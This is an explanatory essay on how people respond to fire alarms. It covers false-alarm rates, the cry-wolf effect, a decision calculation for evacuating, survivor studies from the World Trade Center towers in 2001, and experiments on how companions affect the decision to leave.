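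Even people who recognise the tone of a fire alarm can't learn from it where the fire is, how big it is or which exit to use. In the 1980s British researchers began to study "informative" fire warnings, which add words or a diagram to the sound. Duncan Tong and David Canter, in *Informative Warnings* (1985), evaluated fire alarms in buildings that were in use and found that many people could not distinguish a fire alarm from other kinds of alarm. Bellamy and Geyer (1990) then ran experiments for the Building Research Establishment on which features of an informative warning would get people out quickly. This work shifted attention from how loud an alarm is to how much information it gives, and later designers pursued the same idea with spoken messages.

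### How often alarms are false

Most people hear many more false alarms than real ones. According to Home Office statistics, about two-fifths of the incidents that English fire services attended in the year to March 2024 were false fire alarms, and fewer than a quarter were fires.

These figures probably understate the share of building alarms that are false. They count only incidents the fire service attended, so they leave out weekly tests and alarms that a caretaker silences after finding burnt toast. They also count fires in cars, bins and grass, which don't set off building alarms. Some of the false alarms were mistaken or malicious telephone calls, but most came from alarm equipment. Someone who has worked in the same office for ten years may well have heard only false alarms there.

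In an older breakdown published in Canadian Consulting Engineer, American fire departments estimated that faulty systems caused 45% of nuisance alarms, unintentional calls 27%, and mischief or malice 15.8%. Bomb scares and other causes made up the rest. The article concludes that designers can halve the number of nuisance alarms by installing reliable equipment, which is slightly optimistic because equipment that never malfunctioned would remove only 45%.

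False alarms can make people less responsive to later alarms. People may reason from experience that the next alarm is probably false too, and the sound may frighten them less with repetition. Staff may also stop reacting, and members of the public who look to them for a lead then see no reason to move.

A 2017 column in NFPA Journal, the magazine of America's National Fire Protection Association, describes an airport alarm during which porters kept pushing passengers in wheelchairs through the area where the fire was supposed to be. An employee said alarms happened so often that the porters ignored them unless somebody radioed to say the emergency was real. The columnist wondered who would make all those calls. The porters trusted the radio call, but it depended on someone having time to make it during a fire.

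### When leaving is worth the trouble

People who ignore an alarm are not necessarily being foolish. Leaving costs something, and usually there is no fire. A person who wants to lose as little as possible on average should leave when

chance of a dangerous fire × harm avoided by leaving > cost of leaving

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that leaving takes 20 minutes, most of them spent standing outside. That is a reasonable assumption. When a fire alarm interrupted the Wang Fuk Court inquiry, everyone had to go outside, and the hearing resumed about half an hour later, according to The Standard's *Fire alarm halts Wang Fuk Court public hearing*.

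The harm can also be measured in minutes of life. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 21 million minutes. If ignoring the alarm during a dangerous fire adds a 1 in 200 chance of dying, they lose roughly 100,000 minutes on average. If one alarm in 100 means a dangerous fire, ignoring an alarm loses them an average of 1,000 minutes, and leaving is clearly better. If one in 100,000 does, ignoring an alarm loses them an average of one minute and leaving still takes 20, so it makes sense to carry on working. The time lost is equal either way when one alarm in 5,000 means a dangerous fire.

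There is also a third option, which is to look round before deciding. Suppose that this takes one minute and reveals nine out of ten dangerous fires. If the person sees a fire, they leave, but the late start means that they suffer 5% of the harm they would have avoided by leaving at once. If they miss it, they suffer all of it. The average loss from looking, in minutes, is then

1 + p × [0.9 × (20 + 5,000) + 0.1 × 100,000]

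where p is the chance of a dangerous fire. The table compares the options.

| Chance of a dangerous fire | Loss from leaving at once | Loss from looking first | Loss from ignoring the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | **20 minutes** | 146 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 minutes | **15.5 minutes** | 100 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 minutes | 1.15 minutes | **1 minute** |

Looking first is best in the middle row because it usually saves the 20 minutes outside and still catches most dangerous fires. With these numbers, it is the best choice whenever the chance of a dangerous fire is between about 1 in 85,000 and 1 in 760, so it is unsurprising that so many people respond to an alarm by going to look for other signs of fire.

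But the value of looking depends on how much people can see. If looking revealed only half of all dangerous fires, the average loss in the middle row would rise to more than 53 minutes, and leaving at once would be much better. Someone who looks into a corridor on the 20th floor may not see a fire on the third. At Wang Fuk Court, the foam boards blocked the view from the windows. The calculation also assumes that a one-minute delay does little harm, which is wrong for a fire that can climb a tower in less than a minute.

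People can also learn little from their own experience of alarms. Suppose a resident has heard one false alarm a month for four years and never a real one. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of something that has not yet happened in n attempts as 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 48 false alarms, the estimated chance that the next one is real is 1 in 50, which is 100 times the break-even chance of 1 in 5,000. The resident would have to hear almost 5,000 false alarms, over more than 400 years, to reach the break-even chance from experience alone.

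Laplace's rule assumes that the resident started out knowing nothing about fires. Most people know that dangerous fires are rare, and may reasonably start from a much lower probability. Even so, four years of false alarms is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several centuries. A resident who stops responding after a few dozen false alarms either started from a very low estimate or is treating "usually false" as "safe to ignore".

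They may also believe that they can still leave once they smell smoke. That makes leaving now seem less important, and if they were right, waiting would add little risk. But this was not true in Wang Cheong House, where the staircases filled with smoke almost as soon as the fire began to climb.

Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. An office worker on the ground floor loses a few minutes, while someone with bad knees on the 20th floor may face a painful descent and a long wait for a lift back up. The same history of false alarms can therefore tempt the second person to ignore the alarm long before the first, even though the second person most needs an early start.

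### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's shepherd boy, is the idea that false alarms weaken the response to real ones. The NFPA Journal column treats it as established, and Canadian Consulting Engineer blames frequent nuisance alarms for most of the tendency to ignore alarms in large buildings. The results of direct tests are less clear-cut.

In classic experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, measured signs of fear such as their heart rate, and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they generally showed weaker signs of fear. This shows that a false alarm can weaken fear even when the danger is personal and the warning explicit. But the volunteers could not respond by leaving a building, so the experiments measured how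 afraid they were and not what they would do. People can leave a building without being afraid, as schoolchildren do in drills.

Tornado warnings provide evidence from real emergencies. Around three-quarters of those in the United States have been false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas using tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. It found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

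That is a large effect, but casualties are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter. Later researchers asked people what they did. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet respondents had little idea how high their county's false-alarm rate was, and they disagreed about what counted as a false alarm.

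Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, and a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves. Those who believed more of the warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false ones and also respond more often. People may also describe their own behaviour too favourably in surveys, which weakens the evidence from both this study and Trainor's.

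It is uncertain how far this applies to buildings. A false tornado warning often comes with a violent storm, and a tornado may touch down a few miles away. People can regard that as a near miss, which gives them a reason to respond next time. A fire alarm set off by dust gives them no such reason, so by this argument false fire alarms should damage trust more than false tornado warnings do. But people can check a fire alarm more easily, by looking into the corridor, so lost trust may lead them to investigate more instead of doing nothing.

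Evidence from buildings is limited. *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong* surveyed 327 occupants, some of whom had been through a building fire. Those who had not might take longer to respond, and some would treat an alarm as false or as a test. This is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, because people who have never been in a fire have heard alarms only when there was no fire. But the answers describe what people expected to do, and the difference may instead arise because surviving a fire makes people more cautious.

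In October 2021, Noumeur and colleagues held an unannounced fire drill in an 11-storey hotel tower in Malaysia that had staff but no guests. A recorded message in Malay told the staff that this was not a drill and that they should leave at once. As staff came out, the researchers handed them questionnaires, and 80 gave usable answers. Of the 62 who also listed their actions in order, 15 estimated that they had taken a minute or less to start leaving, and eight estimated five minutes or more. Most began by investigating, waiting or carrying on with what they were doing.

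The researchers then tested whether five things about each person predicted the delay. Staff who had taken part in drills or knew the evacuation procedure tended to start sooner. Familiarity with the fire alarm had no detectable effect, and neither did fire training or previous experience of a fire.

This is weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect. People can be familiar with an alarm without having heard it go off falsely. Staff who had joined more drills tended to know the alarm better, so many of them may have associated the sound with practice in getting out, which could offset any loss of trust from false alarms. Eighty people divided among four categories of delay are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The recorded voice might also have hidden an effect by telling everybody that this time the alarm was real.

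A convincing test would count the false alarms in many similar buildings and then time the response to the next unannounced alarm. None of these studies did that. Breznitz's experiments and the tornado casualties make it likely that false alarms weaken the response somewhat, but they give no reliable estimate of how many minutes of delay a given number of false fire alarms would add.

The effect may also depend on what people learn after each alarm. Canadian Consulting Engineer argues that occupants who are told why an alarm went off will trust the system more and respond better. The NFPA Journal columnist wants managers to announce tests beforehand and give an all-clear afterwards. In the calculation above, someone who knows that Tuesday's alarm was a test has no reason to lower their estimate of the danger when the bell rings unexpectedly on Thursday, while someone who never found out would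 count Tuesday's as another false alarm.

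## What people do before they leave: the World Trade Center in 2001

Someone who hears a fire alarm and thinks it may be real still has to decide what to do. When people do not leave, the usual remedy is more training, to strengthen the association between hearing the alarm and leaving. In a paper for the *Workshop on Building Occupant Movement During Fire Emergencies* (Peacock and Kuligowski, 2005), Norman Groner of John Jay College in New York argues that such training works against people's natural tendency to find out what is happening and then pursue their own goals, such as protecting themselves, other people and things they value.

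After the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, researchers questioned more than 1,000 survivors, whose answers show this tendency in unusual detail.

### From a cue to a decision

The disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry developed the protective action decision model to describe how people respond to warnings of floods, hurricanes and other hazards. A cue first has to reach a person, who has to notice and understand it. The person then has to decide whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. Someone who can't answer one of these questions works out what information is missing, looks for it, and returns to the question. People can repeat this several times before they start to leave.

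Kuligowski built her four-phase account of how people behave in building fires partly on this work. She divides interpretation into judgements about the cue, the situation and the risk. An office worker may recognise the alarm and conclude that the building is on fire, yet decide that a fire 40 floors away is no threat. She also divides the decision into thinking of options and choosing one. People under time pressure think of very few options and often take the first that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing.

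In *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, Kuligowski (2009) reviewed the research on each step and found that some influences help at one step and hinder at another. People who feel short of time are more likely to think they are in danger, but less likely to notice a cue or recognise the situation as a fire. Older adults are less likely to notice a cue and more likely to feel at risk. She found few studies that linked a particular interpretation to a particular action, so the model is better at explaining why people pause than at predicting what they will do next.

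Her account of milling draws on emergent norm theory, which the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian set out in a 1957 textbook. In an office, the ordinary norms are to stay at your desk, finish your phone call and not shout. In an emergency these norms may no longer fit, and people may not know what should replace them. They then mill until the group settles on a new norm, such as that everyone leaves now. Someone who sounds sure may become the leader, whatever their rank. If the theory is right, a whole group may hesitate for minutes and then leave together.

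### The interviews

At 8:46:30 a.m. a hijacked airliner hit floors 93 to 99 of the North Tower. It destroyed all three staircases there, and nobody above the 91st floor got out. A second airliner hit the South Tower at 9:02:59, between floors 78 and 84. The South Tower collapsed at 9:58:59, and the North Tower half an hour later. For the sixteen and a half minutes between the two impacts, people in the South Tower knew or could find out that something terrible had happened next door, while their own building was undamaged.

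NIST first analysed 745 published accounts by 435 survivors and used them to design its own interviews. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) reports the results. The team telephoned a random sample of survivors, drawn from the list of people with badges to enter the towers, and interviewed 440 from the North Tower and 363 from the South. With samples of that size, the percentages for each tower should be within about five points of the true figure for survivors. The team also held 225 face-to-face interviews, averaging about two hours each, and six focus groups with people such as floor wardens, disabled occupants and survivors from near the impact floors.

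NIST conducted the interviews in 2004, so people were recalling a morning more than two years earlier. It could also interview only survivors. Missing the dead has little effect on the figures for the lower floors, where nearly everyone survived, but it matters a great deal for the top of the South Tower, where most of those who waited died.

About two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in a fire drill in the previous year. But most of those drills stopped at the stairwell door, because New York law did not let employers require people to use the stairs in a drill. Just over half of the survivors had never been in one of the towers' stairwells before that day. One survivor from the 80s of the South Tower took the only staircase they knew about.

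### What people noticed

About 63% of survivors from the North Tower first noticed the building move, and another 30% first heard a crash or explosion. People on the lowest floors were as likely to feel the movement as people on the highest. In the South Tower, 51% first heard something, 19% saw smoke, flames, debris or the plane, and only 11% felt anything. Another 13% learned from someone near them that something had happened.

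Even in the North Tower, only 41% of survivors thought at first that their own lives were at risk, and 52% thought so at some point before they left their floor. In the South Tower, the figures were 29% and 42%. In both towers, people were more likely to think that others were in danger than that they themselves were. One person on a floor in the 60s of the North Tower had a fax fail to go through, remembered documentaries that described the building as safe, and went back to the fax machine to try again.

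Fire alarms played very little part in the evacuation of the North Tower. When they first realised that something was wrong, 8% of survivors reported an alarm, and 14% reported one before they left. Fewer than 1% gave an alarm as their main reason for leaving. The most common reasons were the movement of the building and fear, at 20% each. Another 14% left because somebody told them to, and 9% because friends or colleagues were going.

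Announcements did not reach people in the North Tower either. The deputy fire safety director, in the lobby, first told the affected floors to stand by while staff investigated an alarm, and within ten minutes told the whole building to leave by the stairs. Survivors heard none of this, probably because the crash had wrecked communications equipment on the 22nd floor. The lobby staff did not know the equipment was damaged and kept making announcements.

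### What people did, and for how long

The table gives the share of survivors who did each thing at any point before they left their floor.

| Activity | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to others | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered belongings | 46% | 57% |
| Helped others | 30% | 34% |
| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Used the telephone | 16% | 16% |
| Shut down computers | 6% | 7% |
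| Fought fire or smoke | 6% | 1% |
| Carried on working | 3% | 6% |

Talking was the most common activity in both towers, as emergent norm theory would predict. But colleagues would talk after any shock, so this alone is weak evidence for the theory. The kind of information people looked for is better evidence. In the North Tower, 28% of survivors said they had looked for information, and four-fifths of them wanted to find out what had happened, while far fewer wanted instructions.

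One survivor, on a floor in the 90s of the North Tower, felt the building tilt and tried to call the head office, but the long-distance line was dead. The survivor then phoned home, partly to test the line, checked that the company's server was running, and used a first aid kit to stop a colleague's bleeding. Debris and smoke then led the survivor to leave, picking up a briefcase, a fire extinguisher and four diet sodas before heading for the stairs.

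NIST measured the delay from when people realised something was wrong until they left their floor. This is slightly longer than pre-evacuation time as defined earlier, because it includes any time spent walking around the floor.

| Floors | A quarter had left after | Half had left after | Three-quarters had left after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Tower, up to 42 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
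| North Tower, 43 to 76 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| North Tower, 77 to 91 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| South Tower, up to 42 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| South Tower, 43 to 76 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

As in the drills and fires described earlier, a few people who stayed for half an hour or more raised the mean times before leaving. Survivors from the top third of the South Tower took a mean of only 4.2 minutes to leave. The mean for everyone who worked there was almost certainly longer, because the second aircraft killed most of those who were slow.

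These delays were much shorter than those after the 1993 bombing of the same towers, but longer than in most office drills, where people typically start leaving within a minute or two. Half of the people just below the impact took five minutes or more to leave their floor. Some had to dig their way out, get past smoke or help injured colleagues, so not all of that time was hesitation.

### The announcements in the South Tower

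Staff in the South Tower had a harder decision than those in the North Tower. Their building was sound, debris was falling outside, and a full evacuation might have hindered people leaving the North Tower and firefighters going in. The Port Authority police, who covered the complex, were still telling callers to leave. At 8:49 a man from Morgan Stanley asked whether they had announced an evacuation of the South Tower. The officer said they were trying to, and that everybody should get out. At 8:53 someone on the 95th floor asked whether to evacuate all their people, and another officer said yes three times.

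The first public announcement in the South Tower came at about 9:00, about three minutes before the second aircraft struck. It said, "There is a fire condition in WTC 1. WTC 2 is secure," and then asked people to return to their offices, according to wording NIST pieced together from many survivors' memories. Some listeners took this to mean it was safe to go back, and others took it as an order. No survivor interviewed remembered it as telling them to leave.

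A second announcement followed about two minutes later. Somebody on a floor in the 90s was leaving a message on their home answering machine, which recorded the loudspeaker in the background. The announcer again said the situation was in Building 1, but added that "if conditions on your floor warrant, you may wish to start an orderly evacuation". The second aircraft hit within a minute.

The second announcement left the decision to listeners. It did not withdraw the earlier request to go back, and it made leaving depend on conditions on their own floor, which were still normal throughout the South Tower. One survivor was still on a floor in the 70s when the announcement came. This person thought going outside would be more dangerous, and was going from phone to phone with their boss, telling callers that everyone was all right.

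A survivor from a floor in the 60s went through the loop several times. She comforted an upset secretary, collected her things because people were leaving, saw objects flying past and went to the windows to find out why. She then heard an announcement, went back to her desk, and phoned her mother and spouse to say she was safe. Two colleagues came in and said they had seen people jumping from the North Tower and that they should all leave. She collected her things again and got ready to go.

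Most people in the South Tower had decided to leave before any announcement. Depending on which of two survey questions is used, 86% or 91% of survivors began to leave before the second aircraft hit, and 41% were already outside by then. The most common main reason for leaving, given by 26%, was what they had seen of the North Tower. About three-quarters of the people above the 78th floor got below the impact floors in time. Elevators helped, since a third of the survivors from the top of the tower used one.

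Many survivors named the 9:00 announcement as an obstacle. It is unclear how many people died as a result of it, because those who obeyed it and went back to the upper floors were the least likely to survive and be interviewed. Of the roughly 630 occupants of the South Tower who died, only 11 had started below the 78th floor.

The announcement was probably most dangerous for people in the South Tower who had already started down, or who were waiting for an elevator on the 78th floor, because it gave them a reason to turn back. For most people still at their desks on the top floors, an order to evacuate at 9:00 would have come too late unless they caught an elevator. Survivors of the North Tower went down the stairs at an average of 1.3 floors a minute, and at that speed somebody who set off at 9:00 would have covered about four floors before the second impact. An order to leave at 8:50, when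 the police were already giving that advice by telephone, would have given everybody about twelve minutes.

Staff also turned people back in person. One survivor took an elevator down to the lobby after the first impact, and a guard sent the full car back up.

### What lengthened the delay

Averill and colleagues used the telephone interviews to build a statistical model of the delay. *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) applies path analysis to the same data. Path analysis estimates a chain of equations in which one factor can affect another directly or through a third. The paper concludes that theories developed for evacuating whole communities also hold inside a building.

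The model includes six influences on the delay: the cues people saw or felt, the floor they were on, the information they received without asking, how much risk they perceived, whether they looked for information, and how many things they did before leaving. The number of things they did had the strongest direct effect in both towers, unsurprisingly, since each one took time. The model also describes what led people to do more.

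In the North Tower, people who saw more signs of damage or were higher up were more likely to look for information. Those who looked for information did more to get ready, and getting ready delayed them. This was the main path to delay. The main path in the South Tower had one more step, in which seeing more signs of damage or being higher up made people feel at risk, and feeling at risk made them look for information and get ready. Feeling at risk had no direct effect on the delay in either tower, because many people who felt in danger first tried to understand the danger and get ready to go.

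Cues also lengthened the delay directly, as did information that people had not asked for, although one might expect more evidence of a fire to make people leave sooner. One explanation is that each new cue gave people something else to interpret. Another is that the effect partly runs the other way, because people who stayed longer had more time to notice cues. In the North Tower, 10% of survivors reported smoke when they first realised something was wrong, and 35% had seen it by the time they left. A survey taken afterwards cannot fully separate the two explanations.

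The effect of height looks contradictory at first. People near the top of the North Tower took longer to leave, but the direct effect of being higher up was to shorten the delay. Both can be true, because

total effect of height = direct effect + effects through cues, risk, searching and preparation

In the South Tower, of two people who saw the same things and prepared the same amount, the one higher up tended to leave sooner, perhaps because of the longer way down. This direct effect was about −0.19 standard deviations of delay for each standard deviation of height in the building. But people higher up generally had more to look at and did more before they left. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation of height increased preparation by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of preparation added 0.6 standard deviations to the delay. The indirect effect would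 be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the total effect would be −0.19 + 0.30 = +0.11, so people higher up would tend to leave later overall.

Together, the six influences explain 49% of the variation in delay in the North Tower and 56% in the South. Averill and colleagues call these figures extraordinarily high for a study of evacuation, though they leave about half of the variation unexplained. The model explains only 25% of the variation in who looked for information in each tower, even though this behavior, called milling, is central to its account of delay.

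For HEED, a British-led project, Ed Galea of the University of Greenwich and colleagues interviewed survivors face to face and let them tell their stories at length. In her doctoral dissertation, *Terror Defeated*, Kuligowski analysed 245 of the transcripts from both towers to find out what people did before they reached the stairs or elevators, and why. She found that people consistently developed new norms and new lines of action based on what they thought was happening. This fits emergent norm theory more closely than anything in the telephone survey, which recorded that people talked but not how talking changed their minds.

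NIST's random sample can show how common a behaviour was, while the long interviews can show the order in which people did things and why. Because the two sources agree, it is somewhat less likely that NIST's questionnaire produced the pattern. They are not fully independent, though, because Kuligowski worked on both analyses and brought much the same theory to each.

### An office fire, measured in minutes

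The World Trade Center model ranks influences but does not express their effects in minutes. *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire* (Kuligowski and Hoskins, 2010) does this for a much more ordinary fire. It broke out one winter afternoon in 2008 in the outer structure of a 32-storey American office building, near the first floor. About 4,400 people worked there, though some had gone home. More than 670 returned a questionnaire, and 375 of them gave usable answers.

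The alarm system played different recorded messages on different floors. It told people on the lowest floors to leave. Everyone from the 5th floor up heard that there was an emergency but that they were in a safe place and should wait. Within five minutes, people on floors 5 to 7 heard a second message telling them to go down three floors. People on the 8th floor and above heard the "safe" message again. After about 15 minutes, a live announcement told everyone in the building to evacuate. On some upper floors, the recorded message to stay played again during the live announcement or straight after it.

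Respondents took 10.4 minutes on average to start leaving, with delays ranging from 1 to 45 minutes. Most people below the 8th floor took five minutes or less. Kuligowski and Hoskins estimated how many minutes of delay were associated with each factor, holding the others constant.

| Factor | Change in delay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On the 8th floor or above | +7.31 minutes | 0.74 |
| Each kind of waiting, such as carrying on with work | +1.56 minutes | 0.47 |
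| Each kind of helping, such as looking for others | +1.16 minutes | 0.68 |
| Each kind of preparation, such as fetching a coat | +0.59 minutes | 0.34 |
| Each kind of searching for information | +0.24 minutes | 0.45 |
| Fire-safety training in the building | −1.41 minutes | 0.74 |
| Feeling at risk | −0.01 minutes | 0.71 |

The baseline prediction is 3.75 minutes, for an untrained man under 36 on a lower floor who did none of these things. The prediction rises to about 12.4 minutes (3.75 − 1.41 + 7.31 + 1.56 + 2 × 0.59) if he had training, worked on the 20th floor, carried on working for a while, fetched his coat and shut down his computer. For the same man on the 3rd floor, it is about five minutes.

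An estimate is usually uncertain by about two standard errors either way, so the effect of floor could be from about six to nine minutes. Waiting clearly mattered too. The other effects are less certain. Training might have shortened the delay by up to almost three minutes, or not at all, and each kind of searching might have added up to a minute. All the factors together, including age, sex and disability, account for 29% of the variation in delay, much less than in the World Trade Center model.

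Kuligowski and Hoskins attribute the extra seven minutes on the upper floors mainly to the message that told people to wait. That is plausible, but the upper floors were also further from the smoke, so comparing floors cannot show whether people stayed because the message reassured them or because they noticed less to alarm them. Seven minutes is only about half of the 15 that passed before the live announcement, so many people did not wait for it. Some had seen smoke while the recording said they were safe, and on several floors managers or instructors told their staff to leave regardless of the message.

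As in the World Trade Center, feeling at risk did not shorten the delay by itself, but people who felt at risk spent about two minutes less on each kind of searching than those who did not. People with a disability spent about two minutes more. The overall figure of 0.24 minutes may be small because it averages quick and slow searchers.

In both the office messages and the South Tower announcements, the new instruction did not cancel the old one. Kuligowski and Hoskins recommend that a revised message refer to the earlier one and explain that conditions have changed. Otherwise, people hear two contradictory instructions and have to find out which to believe, which leads to more milling.

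### When milling is worth the time

In both buildings, looking for information added little to the delay directly, while waiting and getting ready to leave added more. This is one reason not to treat everything people do before leaving as the same kind of mistake. Opening a stairwell door to look for smoke can take ten seconds and may save a person's life, whereas shutting down a computer adds to the delay without telling them anything about the fire.

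Checking routes helped several survivors. One, on a floor in the 30s of the North Tower, opened a stairwell door, found thick smoke, shut it again and walked to another staircase. Telephone calls could also help, because people outside the towers could often see more than people inside. A floor warden from the 50s of the South Tower had started down the stairs, remembered the duties of the role and gone back up by elevator. In a call to the company's out-of-town office, the warden then learned that a plane had hit the building and was advised to get out. The warden stayed to look for others and left only after a second call, when the South Tower itself had been hit.

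Of those who looked for information, 43% in the North Tower and 39% in the South Tower failed to find what they wanted. Someone who has asked everyone nearby and learned nothing gains little by asking again, and the cues they already have may be enough to decide. For example, a person who has felt a skyscraper sway and smelled jet fuel can tell that they should leave without knowing the cause.

The danger of a delay also differed between the towers. People below the impact in the North Tower had 102 minutes, and of the roughly 1,500 occupants who died there, about 107 had been below the 92nd floor. Five minutes of talking probably caused few deaths among people below the impact. The same five minutes could be fatal at the top of the South Tower. At 1.3 floors a minute, someone on the 90th floor needed ten minutes to get below the 78th, which left six and a half minutes for everything else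 before the plane hit. From the 98th floor, the walk alone would have taken about 16 minutes. People on the stairs of an undamaged tower may have moved faster, and many took elevators, but the margin was small.

Nobody in either tower knew how long they had to get out, which is a reason to find out what has happened on the way out rather than at one's desk, at least when the route looks clear. In the North Tower, people learned what had happened from a colleague's BlackBerry when they were already in the stairwell, so finding out did not delay them.

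## How other people's behaviour changes the decision

Few people decide alone whether to leave a building. Nearly a quarter of the North Tower's survivors left mainly because other people told them to or were leaving too. Other people can also keep someone from leaving, in two ways.

Other people's behaviour is evidence about the danger. If everyone at the next table carries on eating, perhaps they know that the alarm is a test. Their presence can also make someone worry about looking foolish if they hurry out and there is no fire. Someone may stay because other people's calm convinces them that there is no fire, but fear of embarrassment can keep them there even if they think there probably is one.

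### Other people as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a neighbour's behaviour should change a person's estimate of the danger:

odds of a fire afterwards = odds before × (chance of the behaviour if there is a fire ÷ chance of it if there is not)

Suppose the neighbour may have seen or smelled something, and so leaves 80% of the time when there is a fire and 20% of the time when there is not. An unclear alarm makes the person think there is a 10% chance of a fire, and a clear one makes them think there is a 90% chance. The table gives their estimate after they see whether the neighbour leaves.

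| | Neighbour stays | Neighbour leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear alarm | 3% | 31% |
| Clear alarm | 69% | 97% |

If the person leaves whenever the chance of fire is at least 20%, the neighbour's behaviour determines whether they leave after an unclear alarm, but not after a clear one. But the neighbour's calm is evidence only if the neighbour knows something. Two people who are each waiting for the other to react can reassure each other even though neither has learned anything.

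In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. There was no alarm. According to the account quoted by Grace (2021), 75% of students who were alone responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it. If each student in these groups had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups.

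Latané and Darley thought that people fail to recognise a sign of danger when those around them are relaxed. Grace offers a rival explanation, in which people hold back because they don't want to look scared, and each mistakes the others' feigned calm for real calm. Those who stayed reportedly said they had thought it was probably not smoke. That fits Latané and Darley's explanation, but people who had stayed out of embarrassment might say the same afterwards.

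An experimenter could separate the two effects with one-way glass. A participant who can see another person without being seen gets the evidence without an audience, while one on the other side of the glass has an audience but gets no evidence. The main experiments with fire alarms did not do this, though one of them offers some clues.

### A companion who stays and a companion who leaves

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang. The participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed. A filmed demonstration is weak evidence, but a larger experiment with an alarm and no smoke had a similar result.

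In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested 150 people, mostly of student age, one at a time. They told participants the study was about visual attention and head movements. Each participant stood in front of a screen and judged whether pairs of pictures matched. After ten minutes, the fire alarm above the door went off, with a siren and flashing lights.

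A third of the participants were alone. Another third stood beside an actor who glanced at the alarm, carried on with the task, and shrugged if asked what to do. The remaining third stood beside an actor who looked at the alarm and walked out. Half of each group took part in a real laboratory, and the other half wore headsets that showed a virtual copy of the room, with a virtual companion in place of the actor. The table gives the number who walked to the exit.

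| | Real room | Virtual room | Both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion left | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 38 of 50 |
| Alone | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 26 of 50 |
| Companion stayed | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 9 of 50 |

In the real room, 92% of people left when their companion left, 68% when they were alone, and 12% when their companion stayed. These effects are large, but their exact size is uncertain because each group had only 25 people. Compared with people who were alone, those whose companion stayed had about 16 times the odds of staying (95% confidence interval 4 to 81), and those whose companion left had about 5 times the odds of leaving (1.2 to 39).

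Afterwards, 91% of people in the real room said they had recognised the fire alarm, and only 20% had thought it was part of the experiment. Some of those who stayed might have left if the test had run longer. It ended with the last set of pictures, probably about four minutes after the alarm.

Among people who did leave, the companion had no detectable effect on how soon they started. In the real room, people who were alone took an average of 26 seconds to start leaving, and those whose companion left took 21. The companion took about ten seconds to get out, so most of the participants in the second group probably started after the companion had gone. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a companion affects whether people leave within a few minutes than that a companion makes them start sooner.

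Kinateder and Warren also asked participants to rate how much risk they had felt, from 0 to 100. If a calm companion influenced people mainly as evidence that they were safe, participants with one should have felt less risk. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions or help predict who left, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But participants gave the ratings after the test, and the differences were fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08).

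The effect of a virtual companion is also consistent with embarrassment causing much of the holding back. Participants were told that this companion was a recording of the previous participant, so it could not judge them. A companion who stayed reduced the share of people leaving from 68% to 12% in the real room, but only from 36% to 24% in the virtual one. A companion who left raised the share by 24 percentage points in both. This evidence is not conclusive, because a recording is also a poor guide to whether an alarm ringing now is real. Participants had also been told that the next person would see a recording of them, so they may still have felt watched.

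Virtual rooms can distort behaviour in other ways. In the virtual laboratory, 68% of people thought the alarm was part of the experiment, and fewer people left than in the real laboratory. Shaw, Lawson and colleagues (2019) found the opposite distortion in *The Heat is On*, where 43 people in a virtual office fire delayed less than people do in real fires.

### Cinemas, theatres and tunnels

A real crowd is quite different from a laboratory companion who answers in single words. In *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation*, Nilsson and Johansson (2009) analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema and measured when people recognised the alarm and when they started to move. Their results suggest that people influence each other more when the alarm is unclear or uninformative, and that people close by have more influence than people further away.

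The result about unclear alarms matches the Bayesian calculation, in which a neighbour's behaviour matters most when the alarm leaves people in doubt. But embarrassment could also explain the result, because leaving is more embarrassing when nobody is sure what the noise means.

The result about distance is harder to interpret. People sitting close together can see each other better, but they are also more likely to be friends, and they are a similar distance from the aisle. When 1,200 people were evacuated without warning from a theatre in Kent towards the end of a live performance, their response times depended on their positions relative to the exit aisles (Galea, Deere and colleagues, 2017, *Evacuation Response Behaviour of Occupants in a Large Theatre*). Neighbours might therefore start at similar times even if they took no notice of each other.

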